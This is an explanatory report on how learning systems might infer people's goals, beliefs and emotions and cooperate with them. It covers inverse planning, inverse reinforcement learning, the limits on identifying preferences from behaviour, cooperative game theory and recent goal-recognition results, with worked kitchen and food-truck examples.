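# Can a learning system infer human goals and emotions and cooperate with people and other agents?

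## What is being asked, and the concepts it needs

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. Chatbots, recommendation engines and the software that steers some robots are examples. People increasingly want such systems to work alongside them or on their behalf, and the work goes better if the system can tell what the person wants. The question of this report has three parts: can a learning system work out what people want and intend, can it work out what they feel, and what does it need to cooperate with people and other agents? An agent is anything that chooses actions, human or machine.

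Helping a friend cook can involve all of this. A guest arrives early at a friend's house and offers to help with dinner. The host is busy and hands over a knife without mentioning the menu. The guest sees onions, rice, a lemon and a wedge of cheese on the counter and has to decide what to do next.

### What the guest could get wrong

A preference is a ranking of outcomes, such as a host wanting risotto for dinner more than any other dish. An intention is what a person has settled on doing. With no stock in the cupboard, the host has decided to make a rice salad instead, so a guest who correctly guesses the preference but not the intention will start frying rice for the wrong dish. People also act on their beliefs, which can be false. If the host walks to the fridge for butter, unaware that it ran out yesterday, an onlooker who knows the butter is gone can explain the walk only by inferring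 that the host believes there is some left.

An emotion is a state that a person is in, and tears are at best evidence of that state. The host's eyes, for example, are wet because of the onions.

Choice and approval are also easy to mistake for preference. A choice is what someone picks from the options at hand. The host bought the cheap cheese because the shop had no other, so the purchase is weak evidence of what the host likes. Approval is a favourable judgement of something, often of what somebody else has done. When the guest cuts the onions badly and the host says "perfect, thank you", the host may only be polite, and a guest who learned from thanks alone would keep cutting them badly.

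Not everyone uses "preference" in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that the disciplines that rely on the word analyse it differently. Economists have argued over whether preferences are regularities in behaviour or states of mind. The philosopher Guala rejects both readings and holds that a preference is a disposition that depends on beliefs. The trip to the fridge shows why beliefs matter on any of these views. If the host's beliefs about the butter change, the host's behaviour changes too, even though the host still ranks the dinners in the same order.

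The vocabulary comes from three fields that initially had little to do with machine learning. In economics, Paul Samuelson introduced "revealed preference" in a 1938 article. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. In psychology, "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to others. They called such a system of inferences a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. The study of emotion entered computing later. In *Affective Computing*, an MIT Media Laboratory technical report, Picard defined the field as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". She dates the definition to 1995, and Picard (2010) recalled that people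 had found the idea ludicrous.

### Four terms in more exact form

Researchers represent a goal or preference with a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number. R(s, a) is the number for taking action a in state s. For the host, serving the salad by eight might be worth 10 and burning the onions −3, but the reward function doesn't specify what the host will do.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of an agent taking each action in each situation, written π(a | s). When the onions are chopped and the bowl is empty, the host's policy might give "add the rice" a probability of 0.9 and "stop to answer the phone" 0.1. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that could explain behaviour like this.

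To make that inference, a system needs a human model, which is the set of assumptions or the learned predictor it uses to predict how people act. One common form is P(a | s, R), the probability that a person with reward function R takes action a in situation s. The model may be crude, which can make the inference wrong. For example, a guest who assumes that the host never makes mistakes will conclude that the host dropped an egg on purpose as part of the recipe.

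Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. A narrow mathematical version is P(goal, belief | actions), the probability of each combination of goal and belief given what the person has done so far. The psychological concept is broader, covering pretending, doubting and guessing, for instance, and an agent can have part of it without the rest. *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Call and Tomasello, 2008) reviewed recent research on the question Premack and Woodruff had asked thirty years earlier. It found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, intentions, perception and knowledge of others, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. On that evidence, a chimpanzee in the kitchen might understand that the host wants butter without understanding that the host is wrong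 about the fridge.

### What would count as success

The simplest test of whether a system has inferred a person's goal is whether it predicts their next action, since actions are visible and easy to score. A stricter test changes the situation so that past behaviour gives no direct guide. If the lemon turns out to be mouldy, a guest who has understood that it was there for sourness will reach for the vinegar, even though they have never seen the host use it. A system ought to count as having inferred a goal only if it passes this stricter test.

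Emotions have no such visible answer. Picard separated emotional expression from the underlying emotional state and pointed out that the two can be only loosely linked. A person may keep nervousness out of the voice and still have clammy hands, while a racing heart may mean fear or a flight of stairs. Her later work, *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion*, describes two ways of sensing a user's feelings, self-report and the expression that accompanies the feeling, both of which are proxies. Anyone who claims that a system "recognises emotion" therefore needs to say how its answers are judged. The standard could be agreement with what the person reports or with what onlookers see in the face, and a system could do well on the second while failing the first.

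Correctly labelling a person's emotion is not enough to determine how to respond. Picard gives the example of a computer that teaches the piano. If the pupil is frustrated and makes many errors, the program might slow down and offer encouragement. If the pupil is distressed but plays without errors, the cause could be a moving requiem or a stuck key, and those call for different responses. In a 2005 talk, *Emotional Intelligence in Agents and Interactive Computers*, she described a character who barges into an office, fails to notice that the occupant is annoyed, ignores the annoyance as it grows, and winks and does a little dance when told to go away. She counted failing to recognise the emotion and failing to respond to it as separate faults.

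Cooperation has to be judged by results. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, describes it as agents seeking ways to improve their joint welfare. For the host and guest, the measure is whether dinner turns out better for both of them than it would have without coordination. How accurately the guest reads the host matters only insofar as it affects that outcome. The test also has to take the partner into account, because a guest who works smoothly with an old friend may get in a stranger's way.

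### Predicting, identifying and helping

Three achievements tend to run together in discussions of this subject: predicting what a person will do, identifying why, and being disposed to help.

Prediction is possible without the other two. A guest who has watched this host cook ten times may know that garlic always follows onion without knowing what the garlic is for. *Chimpanzee minds* describes the equivalent idea about apes as the "behavioural abstraction hypothesis". A chimpanzee could group bristling hair and pursed lips into a category, "threat display", learn that charging tends to follow, and keep its distance without any notion that the other animal is angry. Riemer and colleagues observe in *Position* (2024) that an artificial agent can likewise predict others optimally without forming an explicit description of their mental states.

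Dafoe and colleagues concede that understanding another agent's strategy well enough would be sufficient to find and sustain cooperation, but they argue that observing behaviour will rarely provide that understanding. A strategy covers what someone would do in every possible situation, including the vast majority that never arise. It can't be observed directly, and people sometimes have reason to disguise it. The beliefs and preferences behind behaviour are more compact to learn, and they carry over to new cases. This seems right for the kitchen, where the guest can learn the habit with the garlic by watching ten dinners but needs to know the reason for it to work out what to do when there is no garlic.

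Inferring someone's goal does not by itself make a learner disposed to help, as one of the oldest experiments on theory of mind illustrates. Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videos of a man struggling with problems such as bananas hanging out of reach, then offered her photographs, one of which showed a solution. In the first series she picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. The experimenters then filmed the problems again with a second actor. Sarah chose the good outcome on all eight trials with Keith, her favourite trainer, but on only two of eight with "Bill", for whom she had shown no affection. On Bill's other trials she preferred pictures of a mishap or a useless tool.

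Sarah may have chosen some of the pictures simply because she liked them. To check this, Premack and Woodruff offered the good outcome alongside bad ones that she had found about equally attractive. On Bill's problems she made ten bad choices in twelve trials, and nine of the ten fitted the problem in the video. Choosing the mishap that fits seems to require some grasp of what Bill was trying to do. But the experiment tested one animal in a small number of trials, and Premack and Woodruff could not exclude that Sarah merely thought Bill less competent. They also warned that choosing a picture of an accident is a long way from wishing to cause one. The experiment still raises the important possibility that an agent may represent a person's goal accurately and yet favour an outcome in which the goal fails.

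Riemer and colleagues make a related distinction for language models, the systems behind chatbots. They call the ability to predict others' behaviour "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to act well in light of that behaviour "functional". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes an open problem called the "knowing-doing gap", in which models' stated predictions do not consistently match how they then act. An agent can have functional theory of mind without being helpful, as a poker player does when predicting an opponent's play and betting accordingly.

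The three achievements also don't have to come in a fixed order, each depending on the one before. A guest who washes whatever lands in the sink can be a real help without knowing anything about the menu.

### When interests coincide and when they only overlap

How much the guest's disposition matters depends on what each person stands to gain. Dafoe and colleagues define a game of pure common interest as one in which any increase in one agent's payoff comes with an increase in the others'. Suppose dinner needs one person at the stove and one laying the table, and both people care only about eating on time. Each cell lists the host's payoff first.

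| | Guest minds the stove | Guest lays the table |
|---|---|---|
| **Host minds the stove** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Host lays the table** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither person has any reason to deceive the other, but they can still fail because there are two equally good ways to divide the work and each has to guess which one the other is following. A convention is a settled answer to such a problem that works only if everybody follows it. The second difficulty is that the host hasn't announced the menu, so only the host knows which dishes count as success. Researchers who study artificial assistants call this arrangement an assistance game, in which the human and the assistant share a reward function that only the human knows at the start.

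In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. Suppose the guest is staying for a while, and after each meal each person can wash up or leave the dishes. The payoffs below are those Dafoe and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does.

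| | Guest washes up | Guest leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Host washes up** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Host leaves it** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the guest washes up, the host gets 1.5 by leaving the dishes and 1 by helping. If the guest leaves the dishes, the host gets 0 by leaving them too and −0.5 by washing up alone. The host does better by leaving them either way, and the same reasoning holds for the guest. Both therefore end up with 0, when each could have had 1 by washing up together.

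Cooperation is impossible only in games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Such games are uncommon. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, the vast majority give the players some common interest.

In this scheme, an assistant that fully shares its user's aims is in a game of pure common interest with that user. Dafoe and colleagues call building such an assistant a "vertical" problem, in which one person's wishes take priority, and contrast it with "horizontal" problems, in which the wishes of several parties all count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal ones, since two perfectly loyal assistants would still be in conflict if their users wanted the same parking space.

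### Four capabilities for cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues divide what cooperation requires into four categories: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They offer the list as a way to organise research, so it is a useful classification rather than a tested theory. Other work has adopted it, including the survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024). The categories are easiest to tell apart by the failures each one addresses.

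Understanding means taking proper account of the consequences of actions, what others will do, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. Suppose the guest is happy to work on either of two dishes as long as they and the host cook together, while the host wants to work on the salad regardless. A guest who doesn't know this may start on the other dish, leaving both worse off. Knowing the host's preference is enough to solve the problem. Dafoe and colleagues use "understanding" broadly, to include behaviour adapted to a partner through trial and error, even if nothing in the agent represents the partner's mind.

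Two people can know each other's preferences perfectly and still hesitate to cooperate. Both may prefer fresh ravioli to toast, but making ravioli takes two, and whoever starts alone wastes the evening. This game is called the Stag Hunt. Communication helps them coordinate, because saying "let's make ravioli" gives the listener a reason to join in, which gives the speaker a reason to mean it. To interpret the words, the listener needs common ground, the background knowledge shared with the speaker. The words are also much less convincing when the two people's interests diverge, since the speaker may then gain by misleading the listener.

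Talking does not solve the washing-up problem, because both people already know the payoffs and the host does better by leaving the dishes whatever the guest promises. Commitment, a way to make promises or threats credible, could help. If the host can bind himself to wash up if and only if the guest does, the guest gets 1 for washing up and 0 for leaving the dishes, so washing up is the better choice. An unconditional promise would not work, because if the host were certain to wash up, the guest would get 1.5 for doing nothing.

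Institutions are the rules and social structures around the game. They include contracts, courts and informal norms, such as the norm that whoever cooked does not wash up. They can change the payoffs, or link one evening to the next so that today's behaviour has consequences tomorrow. If the visit has no fixed end, each person can wash up on the first night and then copy what the other did the night before. This strategy, called tit-for-tat, can keep both of them washing up.

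Greater capability does not always lead to more cooperation. Suppose a host and guest both know which night the guest will leave, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. On the last night, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so neither washes up. Washing up the night before therefore earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier night. Dafoe and colleagues give this as an example of how a deeper understanding of each other's beliefs can end cooperation that would have survived shallower reasoning. They also cite experiments on shared funds in which people forced to decide quickly sometimes contributed more than people with time to think.

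## Inferring a goal from a person's path, and what behaviour cannot reveal

People watching a stranger walk across a campus can often tell where the stranger is heading, and sometimes what the stranger expected to find there. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) modelled how people make such judgements and compared the model's answers with people's.

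### The food-truck experiments

A student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks, which sell Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The campus has only two parking spots for the trucks, so at least one truck is always missing. From the office door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

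People who watched this on a screen judged that he wanted Mexican food most, Korean second and Lebanese least. They also judged that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so a rule such as "people want what they walk towards" can't produce this answer.

In the first experiment, 16 participants rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and what he had initially believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues made 78 scenarios by varying the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path. They left out five that did not fit a rational student and analysed the other 73. They then removed parts of the model to see how much each part contributed. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and the participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

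| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full model has the best overall record, but the motion-cue version predicted beliefs about as well. That version, however, had ten weights fitted to the participants' own answers, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters. The full model's score of 0.91 for desires comes mainly from distinguishing seven broad types of scenario, such as "went straight to the near truck" and "checked the far spot and came back". Within each type, its predictions were almost unrelated to the participants' desire ratings, which barely changed with the layout of the buildings.

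In the second experiment, participants could not see the food carts and had to infer from the customer's path where each one stood. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that either of his two favourites might be closed. In one scenario he sees the northern cart, walks until he can see the western one, then returns north and stops. If the western cart had sold Colombian food, he would have gone on to the east to look for something better. So the western cart must be the Afghan one, closed for the day, and the northern one must be Burmese. Participants overwhelmingly favoured that arrangement, and the model ranked it highest too. Over 19 scenarios, the model's judgements had a correlation of 0.91 with the participants', against 0.61 for motion cues.

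Both experiments measure how closely the model's judgements match those of human onlookers. The student is a triangle on a screen, so it has no real food preferences to check those judgements against. A high correlation therefore means that the model interprets behaviour much as people do, but it doesn't show whether people interpret it correctly.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and asks which goals and beliefs would make them sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) had already proposed this framework in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, where they counted emotions among the mental states that people infer from actions. For goals alone, the calculation is Bayes' rule:

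P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each goal before the person moves. The term before it is the likelihood, which says how probable the actions would be if the person had that goal. It comes from the human model, and the usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

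Here Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in situation s for someone with goal g, including what can follow from it, and the sum runs over all available actions. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. The choice is random at β = 0, and the person almost always takes the best action when β is large.

Suppose a student stands at a street corner on a grid. The Korean truck is three blocks north of her, and the Lebanese truck is three blocks east and one block north. She knows where both are and can step in any of four directions. Let Q be minus the number of blocks remaining after the step, let β be 1, and start with a probability of 0.5 for each truck.

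She steps north. If she wants Korean food, she now has two blocks left to walk, while any other step would have left four. The probability of stepping north is then e⁻² / (e⁻² + 3e⁻⁴), or 0.71. If she wants Lebanese food, north and east each leave three blocks while south and west leave five, so the probability of stepping north is e⁻³ / (2e⁻³ + 2e⁻⁵), or 0.44. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants Korean food is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.44), or 0.62. She then takes two steps east.

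| Step | Probability if Korean | Probability if Lebanese | Korean afterwards | Lebanese afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| East | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| East | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The first step wrongly favours the Korean truck, because north is the only good move towards it but one of two good moves towards the Lebanese truck. The second step makes the Lebanese truck more likely. With β at 2, the observer would already give Lebanese a probability of 0.97 after two steps. With β at 0, the probabilities would stay at 0.5, because a random walker's steps give no evidence about her goal. An observer who assumes that people are very reliable learns faster, but also draws a stronger conclusion from a single mistake.

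This example assumes that she knows where the trucks are, so walking towards the Lebanese truck can only be evidence that she wants Lebanese food. The full model of Baker and colleagues drops that assumption. It adds a probability for what the student can see from each point, a rule for how what he sees changes his beliefs, and a prior over beliefs as well as desires. Walking towards the Lebanese truck can then mean that he was hoping for the Mexican one. Even a brief pause when the far spot comes into view counts as weak evidence of disappointment.

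### From a list of goals to a reward function

With only two trucks, the list of possible goals is short, but in most settings nobody can list every goal a person might have. People also trade off several things at once, such as distance and shade. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore searches for a whole reward function instead of choosing from a list of goals. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000, according to a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which compares the method with an older one from economics.

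Copying a person's habits would be easier than inferring their goal, but, as with the mouldy lemon, past habits give little guidance once conditions change. The same problem arises on a national scale in Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with so little variation that past sales are little help in predicting the effects of a lower tax. Economists instead estimated what Danish drivers want from their cars and simulated their choices under other tax rates. Rawat and Rust report that, in the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. The value of this forecast depends on whether the estimated preferences are right.

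Ng and Russell originally looked for a reward function under which the observed policy beats every alternative by the widest margin. This works badly with real demonstrations because people are inconsistent and the recorded features always miss something they cared about. A demonstration may therefore not be clearly the best under any sensible reward function.

Abbeel and Ng took a different approach in 2004. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. For a walker, these might be the distance covered, the stairs climbed and the metres of shade, with weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. A path's feature counts are the totals of each feature along it, and its reward is θ₁ × distance + θ₂ × stairs + θ₃ × shade. If the list of features is complete, a learner whose paths have the same average counts as the walker's earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Matching the counts therefore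 lets the learner do as well as the walker by her own standards, without revealing her weights.

Many policies can match the same feature counts. The maximum-entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, selects the one that spreads its choices as evenly as the match allows, so it adds no preference beyond what the data require. Suppose a walker has two equally long routes to work and takes the one through a park on eight days out of ten. The average count for the feature "park" is 0.8, so the model must give the park route a probability of 0.8. Maximizing entropy under this constraint produces the Boltzmann rule again, with P(park) = e^θ / (1 + e^θ), where θ is the weight on "park". The weight that gives 0.8 is θ = ln 4, or about 1.39.

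The program finds the weight by repeated correction. It starts at θ = 0, where the model predicts that the walker chooses the park half the time. The walker's count exceeds the model's by 0.3, so the program raises θ and recalculates, repeating this until the gap closes. With thousands of streets, the program must, before each correction, solve a planning problem and work out how often the walker would visit each street under the model.

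Inverse reinforcement learning can predict routes well at scale. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes in a held-out sample of taxi journeys in Pittsburgh. A later system for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of the method.

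The observer still can't tell why the walker skipped the park on two days. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives the Boltzmann rule from two different explanations of such choices. In the economists' explanation, the walker always takes the route that is best for her that day, but which route is best depends partly on a temporary private factor, such as a sore foot, that the observer can't see. In the machine-learning explanation, her objective includes a bonus for varying her choices. If the private factors follow a particular statistical distribution, both explanations give identical probabilities for every path, so recorded choices can't show which is right. For a one-off choice like this, the same formula also fits a walker who simply makes mistakes, which matters because an assistant should treat a mistake differently from a sore foot.

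### Different rewards, same behaviour

An answer is identifiable if enough data of the kind available would single it out. A person's reward function is not identifiable from their behaviour, even when the observer has the right model of how they act.

One ambiguity is the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to the reward for every step if the number of steps is fixed. Under the Boltzmann rule, only the product of β and the reward matters. In the food-truck example, a penalty of 1 per block with β = 2 gives the same predictions as a penalty of 2 per block with β = 1. An observer therefore can't distinguish a person who cares a little and chooses carefully from one who cares a lot and chooses carelessly. This doesn't affect one person's ranking of outcomes, but it becomes a problem when an assistant has to weigh two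 people's wishes against each other.

Reward shaping is a less obvious ambiguity. Take any function h that gives each state a number, called a potential, and define a new reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state, E is its average over chance, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Both reward functions produce the same policy. With γ = 1, adding the extra terms along a path from s₀ to s_T cancels everything except h(s_T) − h(s₀), which is the same for every path between those two points.

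Suppose h is 5 in a courtyard and 0 everywhere else. The new reward function adds 5 for stepping into the courtyard and subtracts 5 for stepping out. These cancel for a student who passes through on the way to lunch, so she takes the same path she would if she didn't care about courtyards. An observer can't tell from her path whether she is indifferent to courtyards or loves entering them and hates leaving.

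The difference appears when the environment changes. Suppose builders reroute the courtyard door to open straight onto the street. If the observer has recorded the bonus as a reward for using that door, the estimated reward function still adds 5 for using it, but no penalty for leaving the courtyard now offsets the bonus. The function therefore predicts that the student will go out of her way to use the door, even though she has no reason to.

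With ten places and four actions in each, a reward function contains 40 numbers, but the policy supplies only 30 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each place must add up to 1. Economists often supply the missing ten by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every place, for example that leaving a shop without buying is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly while predicting incorrectly what people will do under new conditions. They also give an extreme case in which setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it produces a perfect fit, even though the resulting "reward function" only restates the behaviour.

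Watching the same person in different environments helps. According to the survey, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that an observer can identify an agent's rewards up to a constant after seeing it act in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. The rebuilt door provides a second environment, and a student who ignores it shows that she never cared about the courtyard. But the proof assumes that the observer already knows how a person turns rewards into actions.

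### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer has to learn how a person plans as well as what they want. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy. To isolate the problem, they assume that the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so more observation would add nothing.

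Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and always returns the observed policy π.

The ambiguity remains even if we exclude planners that ignore what the person wants. For any planner p, define its negative, −p, as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If (p, R) fits the person's behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. When p is fully rational, −p is fully anti-rational and always chooses the worst action available. A student who walks to the Korean truck every day may like Korean food and be good at getting it, or she may equally hate it and be perfectly bad at avoiding it.

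Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, doesn't help an observer choose between the two stories, even though the second seems absurdly complicated. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. All five accounts in this table fit the same student.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the student |
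|---|---|---|
| Ignores its input | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and walks there anyway |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | She wants each step for its own sake |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | She dislikes each step and always picks what she dislikes |
| Competent, with human biases | Positive for Korean food | She likes Korean food |
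| The negative of that planner | Negative for Korean food | She hates Korean food and keeps getting it |

In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The top three accounts add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to this minimum. The bottom two are nearly equal in length, because adding two minus signs to a program for one turns it into a program for the other.

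Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible account, the fourth in the table, is more complex than the top three, and that a preference for simplicity would therefore favour the wrong answers. This is a conjecture, which they argue for but do not prove. A sensible account has to specify every human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It must also settle questions people disagree about, including what counts as rational. They see the long failure to find a simple way to separate people's wants from their errors as further evidence.

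The conjecture is plausible, but the most troubling part of the result holds without it. Even if the sensible account were very short, its negative would be about as short, and an assistant would have no basis for choosing between helping the student and thwarting her. The proof does depend on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right answer is a single character and every alternative is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only languages in which basic operations, such as flipping a sign, take little code. That restriction seems fair, because designing a language to favour the right answer would require already knowing it.

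### What can settle the matter

In practice, nobody starts from such complete ignorance. An observer who adopts the Boltzmann rule with a positive β has already ruled out anti-rational people. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. They call them normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. People must share many of them, since their judgements of one another often agree. Participants in the food-truck experiment agreed well enough for a model to predict their average ratings, and that model assumed the student was mostly rational.

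Goal inference is therefore still possible under the theorem, but it depends on good assumptions. Suppose an advertisement manipulates a man into buying a watch. His behaviour is consistent with his being rational and wanting the watch, but also with the advertisement having overridden his judgement when he wanted to keep his money. A system that assumes people always act on their preferences will choose the first explanation and show him more advertisements. Systems that learn from people's ratings have the same problem, because rating is also a behaviour.

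Boltzmann rationality is a doubtful assumption because it treats errors as independent, while many human errors repeat. Suppose a student who only wants to get to class takes the long way because she doesn't know that a footbridge has reopened. An observer assumes that someone who only wants to arrive would take the long way with probability 0.1, and someone who enjoys the walk would take it with probability 0.5. Each morning she takes the long way, the observer's odds that she enjoys the walk are multiplied by five. After five mornings the odds have grown 3,125-fold, and the observer is almost certain, wrongly, that she enjoys the walk.

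The remedy is to model false beliefs. In the food-truck study, when Baker and colleagues removed the possibility of a false belief from their model, it became worse at predicting people's judgements of both desire and belief. But modelling beliefs adds to the unknowns that must be inferred. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a poker hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Her opponent, Bob, is playing with great confidence, and she calls. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have that pair. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have it. Her call is rational under either explanation, although the two reward functions are exact opposites.

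An observer can infer more from behaviour when outside knowledge settles one of the unknowns. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. Each player's choice of where to serve was then evidence of how likely they thought different serves were to succeed. Similarly, participants in the second food-truck experiment knew the customer's preferences, so they could infer from his path where the carts were.

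Observing a person in varied environments helps with the ambiguity caused by shaping, but it helps less with the one the theorem describes. However the campus is changed, the anti-rational student who hates Korean food will still behave exactly like the rational one who loves it. A new situation can distinguish the two only if the observer assumes something about the student's planner. For example, we might learn what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only because we assume she would then act in her own interest.

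Combining several kinds of evidence has the same limit. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy covers every action, so it can include sighs, facial expressions and answers to questions. Asking the student what she wants for lunch is usually the quickest way to find out, but treating her answer as true assumes that what she says matches what she wants. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and it fails in different circumstances, such as when she is being polite. It is therefore sensible to use several sources with different weaknesses, although some assumptions are still needed however many sources are used.

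An observer could also look for evidence inside the agent. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the observer knows what the program's variables stand for, and working out the equivalent for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

### Goal recognition in 2026

Goal recognition is a narrower task than inverse reinforcement learning. The system receives a list of possible goals and part of a person's behaviour, and has to pick the right goal from the list. The list makes the task much easier because it excludes strange possibilities, such as the person wanting each step for its own sake.

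*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) addresses habits that a model of efficient behaviour would miss. In its example, a woman has two equally quick routes to the grocery shop, one starting north through a park and the other starting east, and she always goes through the park. One morning she sets off east. An observer who assumes only that she is efficient can't tell whether she is going to the shop or to work, while one who knows her habit will guess work. GRAIL learns such habits by imitation, training one policy for each goal on recorded paths towards that goal. It then compares a new path with what each policy would have done and picks the goal whose policy matches best.

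The main tests used a small grid and a simulated robot arm. Elhadad and colleagues report that when the simulated walkers had fixed habits of this kind, GRAIL's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was more than 0.5 higher than that of a system that expects efficient behaviour. The gains were smaller when the walkers added pointless turns. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, the simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.84 against 0.57. With two goals and 10% visible, it scored 0.80 against 0.83, but results varied too much between tasks for that difference to mean much.

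GRAIL doesn't need people to be rational, but it does need recordings labelled with the right goal, and it needs habits to stay the same. The labels replace a normative assumption because they identify each walker's goal. The walkers were scripts and trained software, so the results provide little evidence yet about how GRAIL would cope with human habits.

Language models don't need such recordings, because they can draw on what they have read about how people and machines do things. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested four models on standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each prompt contained the rules, the starting position, the possible goals and some of the actions in order. They compared the models with a conventional program that uses landmarks, the actions that any route to a given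 goal must include. The program favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed. The table shows the percentage of problems each system got right.

| System | 10% of actions visible | 50% visible | All visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 |
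| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, seems to beat the landmark program when few actions are visible. But much of its lead may come from naming more goals, because a system could name several as equally likely and its answer counted as right if the true goal was among them. On the block-stacking problems with 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B named an average of 6.6 goals out of about 20, while the landmark program named 1.3.

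GPT-4o did no better when shown the whole plan than when shown a tenth of it. In Bayesian terms, it had a usable prior but made little use of the likelihood. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how well they combine a growing series of observations, since all of them had learned the vocabulary of these problems. The test format may have contributed, because the models had to give their scores before their explanations and so could not use the explanations to work out the answer. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's frontier model at the time, and newer models may do better. The test assumes that the true goal is on the list and that every reported action happened.

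Preferences are also hard to infer when people are still finding out what they like. Suppose a newcomer to the campus buys Lebanese food on Monday, Korean on Tuesday and Mexican on Wednesday, then Mexican for the next seven lunches. An observer who treats choices as preferences will conclude on Wednesday that she likes all three equally. After ten lunches, the observer will conclude that she likes Korean and Lebanese equally because she chose each once, although she may have found one nearly as good as Mexican and the other inedible.

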